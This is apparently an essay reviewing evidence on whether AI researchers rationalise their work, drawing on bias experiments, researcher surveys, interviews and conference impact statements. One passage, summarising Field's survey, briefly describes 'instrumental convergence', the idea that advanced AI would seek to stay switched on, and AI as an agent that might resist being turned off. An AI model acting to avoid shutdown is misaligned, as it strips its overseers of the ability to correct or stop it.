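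Jettinghoff studied how people treat weak evidence they welcome, instead of strong evidence they resist. Participants saw scientific studies, anecdotes and the opinions of non-experts, and said whether each counted as evidence about a national policy. They were more likely to count an anecdote when they liked the conclusion it supported. A strong prior belief can justify doubting a good study, but it is hard to see how it could make one person's job search evidence about a tax's effect on the whole economy. Across 3,547 judgements, people accepted weak evidence less often than they dismissed strong evidence, so ordinary caution may explain part of the dismissal.

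An AI researcher who dismisses a worrying experiment as artificial may therefore be reasoning well. The Bayesian defence is much weaker if the same researcher then cites a model's good behaviour last week as a reason for confidence.

### People who approve of biased reasoning

Most theories of motivated reasoning assume that people want to be objective and so have to hide their bias from themselves. Jettinghoff examined whether people do want to be objective by asking them how far accuracy, morality, group loyalty and good feelings ought to influence factual beliefs, such as whether torture produces accurate information.

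The answers fell into three patterns in every sample. In a group of 1,249 Americans matched to the population by sex, party and education, 20 per cent were "empiricists", who clearly put accuracy above everything else. Another 49 per cent were "moralists", who thought that the morality of a belief should count as well. The remaining 31 per cent, the "indiscriminates", approved of moral and emotional influences about as much as of accuracy. The proportions varied widely between samples, with empiricists ranging from 10 to 35 per cent.

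Jettinghoff then tested whether people behave the way they say people should. In two experiments, each with more than 1,200 participants, people rated the usefulness of a skill, took a supposed test of it, and received a made-up score that was much better or much worse than they expected. On average, people given bad scores came to see the skill as less useful than those given good scores did, which is the usual self-serving bias. But only the indiscriminates, a minority who had no objection to being biased, showed it clearly, and the bias of the whole group came from them.

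The effects were very small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so the test could have missed a weaker bias among the others. The test was also rather transparent, and Jettinghoff warns that people who disapprove of bias might still deceive themselves when the bias is harder to spot. This happened in two later experiments, where even empiricists began to treat convenient anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to want a conclusion.

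A researcher who openly says they stay optimistic because they could not do the job otherwise is biased but not rationalising. The result for moral motives is more troubling for AI, because researchers at frontier companies mostly give moral reasons for their work, such as curing diseases or keeping a dangerous technology in careful hands. People who pride themselves on following the evidence, as many AI researchers do, may be most vulnerable to bias when the conclusion they want is noble.

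### From small stakes to careers

None of these experiments tested AI researchers, and the stakes in them were a few dollars, a course grade or the life of a mouse. A fortune in company shares could give people a stronger motive to look away than one dollar did, but larger stakes also give them reason to think harder and take moral questions more seriously. Someone who would not click a button to find out whether their choice would lose a stranger $4 might still read every page of a report on whether their work could kill their children.

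An AI researcher has an enormous interest in being right about extinction, but a weaker incentive to be accurate than that suggests. If one engineer among thousands is wrong about AI risk, the error changes the outcome very little, while the belief affects how the engineer feels about their job every day. The students in the mock lawsuit were biased even though they had a stronger incentive to be accurate, since a student who misjudged the case personally bore the consequences within half an hour.

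Self-serving bias could strengthen or weaken over a career. Students adopted their client's view in 40 minutes, and a career lasts decades, among colleagues who mostly share the same view. But years of work also provide evidence that a short experiment cannot. Babcock and colleagues are sceptical that experience cures the bias in lawyers, because someone who keeps losing in court can always blame the judges. They cite studies suggesting that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of schoolteachers' contracts are also biased. AI researchers find out quickly when they are wrong about what a model can do, but they have had no such feedback on whether a superintelligence would be safe.

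Random assignment makes the experiments convincing, but it is also their biggest difference from a career. Unlike the students assigned to be plaintiffs, AI researchers choose their field and employer, often because of what they already believe, and then learn things at work that outsiders don't know. The experiments establish that a stake can change beliefs even without self-selection or inside knowledge, but they cannot show how much of what a company's staff believe is due to their stake.

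The experiments also describe averages. In the hidden version of the sharing game, 56 per cent of the choosers clicked the button even though they had an easy way to avoid the truth, and more than half of the people who decided alone about a mouse turned down the €10. Finding out which kind of person a particular AI researcher is requires looking at what that researcher has said and done.

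## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys have each asked thousands of AI researchers how dangerous they think the technology is and how fast they want it to advance.

If researchers have rationalised their work, those with the most at stake should be the least worried about its risks. People in industry should give lower estimates of the risk than academics, and people with twenty years in the field should give lower estimates than newcomers. Many researchers should also know surprisingly little about the arguments that their work is dangerous. Finding one of these patterns would not prove rationalisation, because each could have an innocent cause, such as calmer people choosing industry jobs. But if the patterns are missing, that is evidence against the simpler versions of the theory.

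### How worried researchers are

Katja Grace has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. AI Impacts published the latest results, from 2024, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Over half of the respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, according to the blogger Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so the figure reflects views in the field better than views at frontier companies.

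*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025) covers the larger 2023 wave, in which 2,778 researchers responded, 15 per cent of those contacted. Each respondent answered one of three versions of the extinction question.

| What the respondent estimated | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similar | 5% | 47% |
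| Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could destroy humanity, so the second row should not be higher than the first. The difference between 47 and 51 per cent could easily be chance. It doubles the median from 5 to 10 per cent because people answer in round numbers. The mean for the first question was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats this figure. These are rough guesses, and a difference of a few points between two groups may mean nothing.

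People who fear AI might be more willing to answer such a survey. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that the median was still 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Most researchers who publish therefore don't deny the danger, but in 2023 most didn't want to slow down either. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose a slower one, 27 per cent the current one and 39 per cent a faster one. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Nobody would then lose ground to a rival, so the replacement argument is no reason to prefer speed. The two thirds or so who didn't choose a slower pace may have expected AI's benefits to outweigh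 a small chance of disaster, or doubted that slowing down would make AI safer.

Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of any shift is unclear.

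Support for safety research is broad and has grown. The share of respondents to the Expert Survey who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues found 68 per cent in a 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which defined safety broadly to include making systems more robust.

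A researcher can say that *society* should do more without committing to do anything themselves. The 2023 survey also described a problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. About 54 per cent of respondents called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This resembles the belief that someone else will deal with the danger, but it could also be a sensible judgement that effort may achieve more elsewhere, since most respondents thought the problem unusually hard.

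Fifty-five per cent of respondents also said that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet in the same survey, more than half put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent or higher. Some respondents must have held both views, or something close to it. They may have been thinking of film robots when they dismissed other people's fears, or they may take a danger more seriously when answering a questionnaire than when arguing with an outsider.

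### Industry and academia

Comparing employers is the most direct test, and the 2023 survey found almost no difference in fear between industry and academia. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5 per cent in both. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the median for each.

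| Long-run effect on humanity | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers expected slightly more good from AI and no less harm. If they were deceiving themselves, they were exaggerating the benefits of their work, which is closer to Bandura's moral justification than to denial. But the difference may also arise because people who expect great benefits from AI have an obvious reason to take jobs building it.

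Two groups can have the same median and still differ greatly. Both could have a median of 5 per cent even if 49 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other answered 10 per cent or more. Industry researchers were also only 61 per cent as common among people who answered the survey as among people who didn't, and those who didn't answer may have thought differently. "Industry" also covers far more than frontier companies, including engineers who improve a retailer's recommendations and have little to excuse.

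Participants with longer careers were slightly less worried. Among all participants, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 51 per cent of those with ten or more years in their field and 48 per cent of those with twenty or more. Bénabou and Tirole's theory that people protect beliefs they have invested in would explain this. Experience would also explain it, because someone who has lived through several waves of excitement about AI has reason to discount the latest one. Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority made little difference.

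Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward the date by which they gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task, from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The fall could be a sign that researchers reassured themselves as the danger approached, although the median stayed at 5 per cent and the mean probability of an extremely good outcome also fell, which a wish for comfort would not explain.

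A second large survey, from the summer of 2024, asked about more ordinary matters. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to 99,516 invitations, or about 4 per cent. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as the theory of rationalisation would predict. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2 per cent of university researchers. But 9 per cent named job losses, which their own employers' products would cause, compared with 7 per cent of university researchers.

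The question about training data is a clearer test of self-interest, since AI companies save a great deal of money if they can train on anything they find online. Among industry researchers, 43 per cent thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, close to the 47 per cent of academics who thought so. If salaries determined opinions, industry researchers would be expected to defend training without permission. But researchers may have less need to defend a company's copyright policy than their own life's work, so this result doesn't settle whether self-interest affects their beliefs about extinction.

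Only 3 per cent of the researchers in this survey named existential risk as their single greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as evidence that public debate gives such risks too much prominence, and criticise Grace's survey for treating researchers as forecasters. AI Impacts criticises the low response rate of O'Donovan's survey. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a person who thinks that misinformation is certain and extinction 5 per cent likely can reasonably name misinformation as their greatest worry. They might also name it because extinction is unpleasant to think about.

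Two thirds of the survey's respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects on the world. The claim that only users are responsible, which is one reason researchers give for carrying on, therefore has limited support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and they also assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to developers and governing bodies.

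Belief in inevitability is more common. In O'Donovan's survey, 51 per cent of respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and they were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or loss of control as their main worry (5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of those who rejected inevitability). Inevitability alone is no reason to hurry. Believing in it and wanting speed would suit a person who needs an excuse, but an enthusiast who has always expected AI to succeed would also hold both views.

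### Researchers and everyone else

AI researchers see much more good in AI than the public does, but roughly the same harms. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87 per cent of researchers thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an official survey from 2023. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. Disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the three harms both groups chose most often.

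O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two surveys with similar findings. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic than the American public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, a view held by 21 per cent of the public. Only 21 per cent of the scientists were simply positive. Scientists who see high risks in AI have probably not persuaded themselves that their work is harmless, but they could still be overrating the benefits that make those risks seem worth taking.

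The public is a poor standard for judging whether experts are biased, because it knows less about AI, and skilled forecasters without a career in the field are a better one. In a 2022 exercise by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues describe, AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, gave 0.38 per cent. If AI experts had talked themselves out of their fears, one would expect the superforecasters to have given the higher estimate.

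The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts expected this milestone later than the superforecasters did, but they would hardly have placed it seven years before the public did if they needed to believe that the danger was remote.

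### Who has heard the arguments

Researchers who have thought more about AI risk tend to worry more. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9 per cent among those who had thought about the question a lot or a great deal, and 5 per cent among those who had thought about it little or very little.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the same pattern in 111 people, a tenth of those invited. The least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63 per cent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that people can always turn off and one that saw it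 as an agent that might resist. Those who saw it as a tool wanted AI sooner and knew less about safety research.

These results could mean that researchers avoid arguments they expect to find upsetting, like the participants who declined to click a free button and learn what their choice would do to a stranger. In the 2023 survey, even respondents who had hardly thought about the matter gave humanity a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something close to it. This makes avoidance more plausible, because most people would want to know more about a risk that large. Either these respondents had some reason not to look into it, or they wrote down "5 per cent" just as a small number and never took it seriously.

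The opposite explanation is that worry comes first and leads people to read. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme case. Before the speakers at Harvard began, the people who had come to hear about the danger gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. A survey taken only as they left would have found high estimates among people who had heard the arguments, and it would have been wrong to attribute those estimates to the arguments.

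The way Field measured familiarity strengthens this second explanation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship for people working on AI safety, and the survey tested knowledge of that community's vocabulary. Knowing the terms may therefore reflect membership of that community, and not knowing them doesn't show that a researcher is avoiding the subject. Many respondents were just as unfamiliar with technical terms outside their own speciality.

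Field's survey included too few industry researchers, about 14 judging by the published percentages, to show whether their views differ from those of academics. Industry researchers agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale) and slightly less that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). If four of the industry researchers had answered one point lower on the first question, that difference would have almost disappeared.

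An experiment could distinguish avoidance from ordinary inattention. Researchers could offer some AI engineers a clear ten-page summary of the case that their work is dangerous, and offer other engineers an equally long summary on a neutral topic, paying both groups the same to read it. If the engineers were just busy, both groups would decline about equally often, but if they were avoiding the subject, the first group would decline more often, especially those who already suspected that the case was right.

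### How hiring can look like a change of mind

An example with invented numbers shows how large a selection effect can be. Suppose the field consists of five equal groups, who put the risk of catastrophe at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The average is 17.2 per cent. If only people who put the risk at 10 per cent or below are willing to join a certain company, its staff will average 5.3 per cent, less than a third of the field's average, even though nobody has changed their mind.

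Selection can also hide a real change. A company with a reputation for caution might attract only people whose estimates are 20 or 50 per cent. The last row of the table shows the case where they then persuade themselves to halve those estimates.

| Who joins | What happens to their beliefs | Staff average |
|---|---|---|
| All five groups equally | Nothing | 17.2% |
| Only those at 10% or below | Nothing | 5.3% |
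| Only those at 20% or above | Nothing | 35% |
| Only those at 20% or above | Each estimate halves | 17.5% |

In the last case, a survey would find the staff about as worried as the rest of the field, and a reader would conclude that working there had no effect. The matching medians for industry and academia in 2023 therefore don't rule out rationalisation. Alexander's observation that AI experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside doesn't rule it out either. It does count against the theory he was attacking, that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices.

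Departures also distort survey results. If the staff who grow more worried resign, as Jacob Coxon did, the average level of worry at the company falls even if no one who remains becomes calmer. Someone who surveyed the company every year might wrongly attribute the decline to employees' share options.

### The missing study

None of these surveys asked the same researchers about AI's dangers before and after they took a job. A study that did so could distinguish researchers who already held their views when they took the job from those who changed their minds afterwards. It would start with doctoral students in machine learning before they apply for work, because the students in the mock lawsuit became biased as soon as they knew which side they were on. The doctoral students would estimate the risk of catastrophe and say how fast they want AI to advance, how replaceable they are, and whether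 a careful company makes the race safer. They would answer again six months and two years after starting work, and after leaving.

The best comparison group would be people who turned down offers from the same companies, since the companies judged both groups good enough to hire. Suppose the average answer among those who joined fell from 15 per cent before the job to 10 per cent after two years, while the average among those who declined stayed at 20 per cent. The initial 5-point gap would be due to selection, and the further 5 points would have appeared after the choice. If both groups had dropped by 5 points, the more likely cause would be news that reached everyone.

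But people who turn down a fortune also have a motive to change their views, and may come to think the work more dangerous so that the sacrifice seems worthwhile. If their average rose from 20 to 23 while the joiners' fell from 15 to 10, the gap would grow by 8 points, 3 of them from the people who stayed out. The study would therefore need to report each group's change separately. It could also add a third group of candidates whom the companies narrowly rejected, since they would have neither a job to defend nor a sacrifice to justify.

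The answers would have to be anonymous, because employees who expect their company to see them may report its official view. A private code could link each person's answers over the years without a name, and a university could hold the data. If individual estimates typically drift by about 15 points between surveys, detecting a 5-point difference between groups would take about 16 × 15² / 5² = 144 people in each, by a standard rule of thumb. The hardest part would probably be finding 144 people who turned down a job at a frontier company.

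Even this study could not fully separate self-deception from what employees learn from a company's unreleased models and safety tests. It could reduce the problem by including questions on which the job provides little private information, such as whether the Chinese government would honour a treaty. If new employees became more certain after joining that China would cheat, and people who had turned down the same offers did not, secret test results would be a poor explanation for the difference.

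## Interviews with AI developers and studies of their papers

A questionnaire can record that a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, but an interviewer can also ask why that researcher still works on AI. Interviewers learn which justifications people in the field find respectable and whom they usually blame. But most interviewees chose their careers years earlier, so their answers can't show whether a reason led to the choice or came after it.

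*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals. Thirty took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the field famous, and 13 people took part both times. Anthis found the participants through LinkedIn attendance lists for AI events. The participants included managers, data scientists, software engineers, a lawyer and a diplomat. The paper describes only one of them, a researcher it calls Ryan, as working at a leading AI lab. So although the interviews are good evidence of how people across the industry talk, they provide little evidence about frontier companies.

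### Who gets the blame

Most participants agreed that AI was already changing society but found it hard to say who was responsible for the harm. Most often they blamed the data. "There's no such thing as bias in an AI," said Paul, a professor, who argued that a system given bad data will produce bad results. (All names are pseudonyms.) Edward, an entrepreneur, blamed the users. He thought the methods have no moral component, because a government can use AI to track dissidents and a biologist can use it to monitor whales. Simon, who sold AI customer-service tools, said in 2021 that people pile "bits on bits on bits on bits" until nobody is accountable for the whole. In 2023 he said that a computer is only as biased as its data.

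Blaming the data is partly right, because a hiring model trained on a company's past decisions will pick up the prejudices in them. But people chose that data and decided that the model was good enough to use. Some participants made this point themselves. Manish, a manager, said developers "can't blindly close our eyes and say 'data in, data out'". Divya, a data scientist, first said that no specific group was responsible, then added that only developers who knew how the data had been processed could remove the bias.

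Developers gave similar answers in earlier interviews. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), they left the main responsibility to the user, no matter how responsibly they did their own work. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The practitioners said that laws, employers and clients set the terms, that practitioners build the system, and that users and the machine itself determine what happens next. They accepted some responsibility for their own part. One said that their company advised clients and refused to do anything illegal, but that "ultimately, it's up to the client".

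Another participant said that accountability never came up with clients, because clients don't understand how the algorithms work. If so, clients can hardly make the ethical decisions that practitioners leave to them. Each side can honestly say that the other is better placed to prevent harm, since only clients have the power to decide and only practitioners understand the algorithms.

A third participant praised their employer as "highly, highly ethical" but could not remember what the letters in its motto stood for. This person probably got more reassurance than guidance from the motto, since they could not consult principles they had forgotten, although they may have picked up good habits from colleagues.

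### Trade-offs and refusals

When Anthis and colleagues asked participants about trade-offs between their values, some said there were none or talked only about goals that support each other, even when pressed. Davood, a data scientist, saw no conflict between ethics and profit, because if a model is untrustworthy, "Nobody's going to basically use it." This belief is convenient for anyone who wants both. It is also a factual claim, and one of Orr and Davis's participants gave an exaggerated example of the two conflicting. A company tells its data scientists to maximise profit and gives them no moral guidance, and its adverts end up on a neo-Nazi site, where they get "amazing clicks".

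The interviewer's wording may have produced some of the denials. Melissa, a manager, rejected the idea of a "sacrifice", the interviewer's word, and preferred to talk about which problems were most urgent. She may have disliked the loaded word without denying that choices involve trade-offs.

Participants who saw trade-offs usually left them to other people. Marco, who held a senior position in AI policy, said he told others that they would have to choose and didn't hold either choice against them. Darius, a data scientist, expected people to keep building larger systems, "whether that's good or bad", and added, "It's not for me to judge". Richard, a researcher, spoke of already having "my ethics covered". Sergio, a software engineer, said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely". His reaction sounds like the avoidance of unwelcome arguments, for which surveys gave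 only indirect evidence, but people also stop listening when they think someone is exaggerating.

Those who did discuss morality tended to stress either AI's benefits or its risks. In Bao and colleagues' survey, by contrast, the largest group of AI scientists saw both as high. The difference may come from the method, since survey respondents answer questions about both, while interviewees can keep to whichever they prefer.

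Erik, an entrepreneur, is the clearest example of a developer who didn't pass the decision on to others. When a government offered his company a project to automate a university's scholarship decisions, he blocked it and tried to persuade the government that it was a bad idea, which financial self-interest can't easily explain.

Erik was an entrepreneur, and an ordinary employee might not have been able to stop his project. But employees have power when they act together. Orr and Davis recall that in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for Pentagon drones, and Google halted the work. Orr and Davis regard the case as an anomaly, but it is still a reason to doubt large groups of skilled engineers who say that such decisions are out of their hands.

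Both refusals concerned a single use of AI, and the people who objected could keep building it for other purposes. A capabilities researcher whose work makes models better at everything has no single contract to turn down, so one who objects to the work as a whole has to change jobs.

### Deepfakes and supply chains

Volunteers on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, have no client or chief executive to blame. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied developers of a deepfake tool that puts one person's face on another person's body in a video. Most deepfakes online are pornography of women who did not consent to it, as Widder notes in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022).

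These developers had nobody above them to blame, but the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke identifies four arguments they used to deny responsibility. They invoked "Freedom Zero", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. They also argued that their work was open, that technology is just a tool, like a hammer, and that deepfakes were inevitable.

Freedom Zero is unusual among these justifications because the free-software movement adopted it decades before deepfakes existed. According to Stack Overflow, the Free Software Foundation argues that a licence must not forbid even torture, because the ban would be unenforceable and many differing ethical conditions would push people back to proprietary software. A developer who already believed this when they worked on the tool was applying a principle, but one who discovered it after the first complaint about pornography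 may have been rationalising.

The inevitability argument is also stronger here than in most of AI, because once the code is public, others can copy it and continue the work if the original developers stop. But the developers made this possible by publishing the code, so the argument is a better reason for continuing now than for having started.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions in guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often thought that answering these questions was beyond their power or ability, or was not their job. Widder and Nafus traced this to the way people build AI products from parts that others have made. An engineer who trains a general image-recognition model may not know that a customer will use it to identify protesters, and the customer did not choose the training images.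 Both can regard the harm as someone else's responsibility. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which everyone can plausibly blame another part of the supply chain.

*No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the obstacles to accountability into nine categories. Some are facts about the systems, such as the difficulty of tracing a harm to its cause, and an engineer who cites one of these may be right. Others are ways of talking about AI, such as presenting it as inevitable or too complex to govern.

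The supply-chain defence is weaker for researchers at frontier companies, which often choose the training data and train, test and sell the model themselves. The next person in the chain may be a colleague. These researchers can still say that they don't control what customers do, but they have less reason to say that they couldn't have found out what the model was for.

### One remark, two readings

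A practitioner at a private company told Orr and Davis, "We were a technology provider, so we didn't make those decisions". The practitioner compared the work to making guns for the army, where "you just did your job and you made the tool".

A researcher looking for moral disengagement would split the remark into phrases and match each to a mechanism on Bandura's list. The table shows how that might go, along with invented circumstances in which the same words would accurately describe the speaker's limited power.

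| Words | Coded as moral disengagement | Accurate if |
|---|---|---|
| "a technology provider" | Euphemistic labelling: the phrase hides what the technology does | The company supplied general software and had no part in the client's project |
| "we didn't make those decisions" | Displacement of responsibility onto the client | The client decided how to use the system and never consulted the company |
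| "you just did your job" | Displacement of responsibility onto the employer | The speaker had no say in which contracts the company accepted |
| "you made the tool" | Disregard of consequences: the story stops before anyone uses the tool | The tool had many uses, and nobody could have foreseen this one |

The comparison with guns counts against the last innocent reading, because anyone who supplies an army with guns knows what the guns are for. The other three readings could well be true.

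A second coder would usually label the same remark independently, and the two would then compare labels. Close agreement would show that the definitions were clear, but not that the speaker was disengaging, because both coders would be judging the same words. To find out, they would need to see the contract and ask whether the company could have attached conditions to the sale. It would also help to know whether the speaker had ever objected to a project. Orr and Davis treated the gun comparison as one of the ways practitioners spread responsibility, and did not try to settle the speaker's motives.

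Even with all these facts, the coders would not know when the belief began. One person might take the job because they already thought toolmakers aren't responsible for how others use their tools. Another might adopt that view after an uneasy first month. Both could give the interviewer the same explanation. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 13 people twice, but this doesn't solve the problem because most of them were already working in AI at the first interview.

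Interviewers can learn more about researchers' reasoning by presenting an argument and listening to the reply. In 2022 Vael Gates presented about 100 AI researchers with arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Some months later, about half told Gates that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Researchers who were working hard to protect a comfortable belief should have been harder to influence, so many of those interviewed may never have thought much about the question. But researchers who avoid the subject would probably have declined the interview, and some participants may have told Gates what they thought Gates wanted to hear.

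### What researchers write in their papers

Researchers choose whether to mention responsibility in their papers, whereas in interviews a stranger has asked them about it. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 of the most cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand, recording which qualities the writers presented as desirable. The writers valued performance in 96 per cent of the papers and novelty in 77 per cent, but no paper mentioned justice or autonomy.

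Only two of the 100 papers mentioned that the work could do harm, and only one of those discussed it. Sixty-eight per cent did not mention any need in society that the work might meet, and only 4 per cent argued carefully that it met one. Most of these researchers probably did not think they needed an excuse for their work. If they had felt guilty about possible harm, they would be expected to write about benefits such as curing diseases. Instead, they justified their work by its usefulness to other researchers.

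The share of papers with authors from companies rose from 24 to 55 per cent between the two periods. The papers mentioned harm too rarely in either period to show whether this rise affected how often they did so.

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad effects. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 statements. They counted words similar to "positive" and "negative" as a "crude proxy" for discussion of benefits and harms. The table compares their results with those of Birhane and colleagues.

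| | Highly cited papers, with no general requirement | NeurIPS 2020 papers, with the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects | 32% mentioned a need in society | 90% used a word like "positive" |
| Bad effects | 2% mentioned possible harm | 80% used a word like "negative" |

The studies' different measures can hardly explain the gap between 2 and 80 per cent. Most researchers could say something about harm once the conference asked. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. Their earlier silence was therefore due more to habit than to inability. Similarly, people in Grossman's experiment were much more likely to stay ignorant of their effect on a stranger when they had to click to find out.

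Authors opted out in about 10 per cent of the papers, some by writing only "Not applicable". The share was 25 per cent for theoretical papers and 2 per cent for applied ones, as one would expect if authors opted out because they couldn't foresee any use. Purely academic teams opted out slightly more often than purely industrial ones (11 against 7 per cent), so there is no sign that people in industry refused to answer because they had more to hide, although the industrial figure rests on only eight papers that opted out.

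*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 of the statements. In 27, researchers said or implied that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable, harmful or ethical consequences. In another 30, researchers called their work theoretical but still described possible consequences. Some in the first group may have been dodging the question, but the conference had told authors that they could write that their work had no foreseeable societal consequence. Some copied that phrase almost exactly, so their wording is poor evidence of their private reasoning.

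Twenty-four per cent of the statements indicated who should deal with possible harms. The authors named companies, people who deploy the systems, policymakers, other researchers and sometimes themselves. The harms they wrote about most were bias and loss of privacy. None of the eleven types of impact that Nanayakkara and colleagues describe concerns people losing control of AI, so the statements give little evidence of how these researchers justified that risk.

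Benjamin Biggs and colleagues, whose software reconstructs human bodies in three dimensions from images, used a version of the replacement argument. They wrote that the software was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone". Researchers usually have to persuade reviewers that their method is better than what is already available, but a small gain in accuracy may be enough for a paper and still make no difference to a criminal. However, small gains can add up to a large danger, as they can when companies judge their systems by marginal risk.

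Most authors seem to have written their statements when the research was nearly finished, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement so late. Statements written at that stage can't have influenced the choice of project. They aren't necessarily rationalisations, though, since an author may have thought about the consequences years earlier and written them down only when asked.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility. Authors had to state on the checklist whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, which they could now do anywhere in the paper. The discussion counted towards the page limit, and although the conference allowed an extra page, authors could use it for something else.

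The longest statement of 2020, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The paper's authors included Dario Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic, who went on to build larger models. They must have known that such models might do harm. But some of the paper's authors had mainly analysed harms, so the statement may not reflect how the engineers who trained GPT-3 justified their own part.

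## Researchers' accounts of their own reasons

Some people who build the largest models have publicly explained why they do it, why they stopped, or why their colleagues continue. Most of these accounts date from the autumn of 2026. Like medical case reports, they can show that rationalisation occurs and how it develops, but not how common it is. To judge an account, a reader needs to know what reason the person gave, what changed, what they lost by speaking out, and how long after the events they wrote.

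### Two pioneers on their own past

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, after ten years there, to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". His use of the word "excuse" suggests that this argument didn't quite satisfy him, though it may well be true. Other researchers were working on neural networks, and someone would probably have made the same advances some years later.

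The remark is better evidence of how Hinton coped with having done the work than of why he did it. In the same interview he said he had expected machines smarter than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away. A researcher who believes that has no obvious need for an excuse. The replacement argument may have become important to Hinton only after he became frightened, as a comfort about something he could no longer change.

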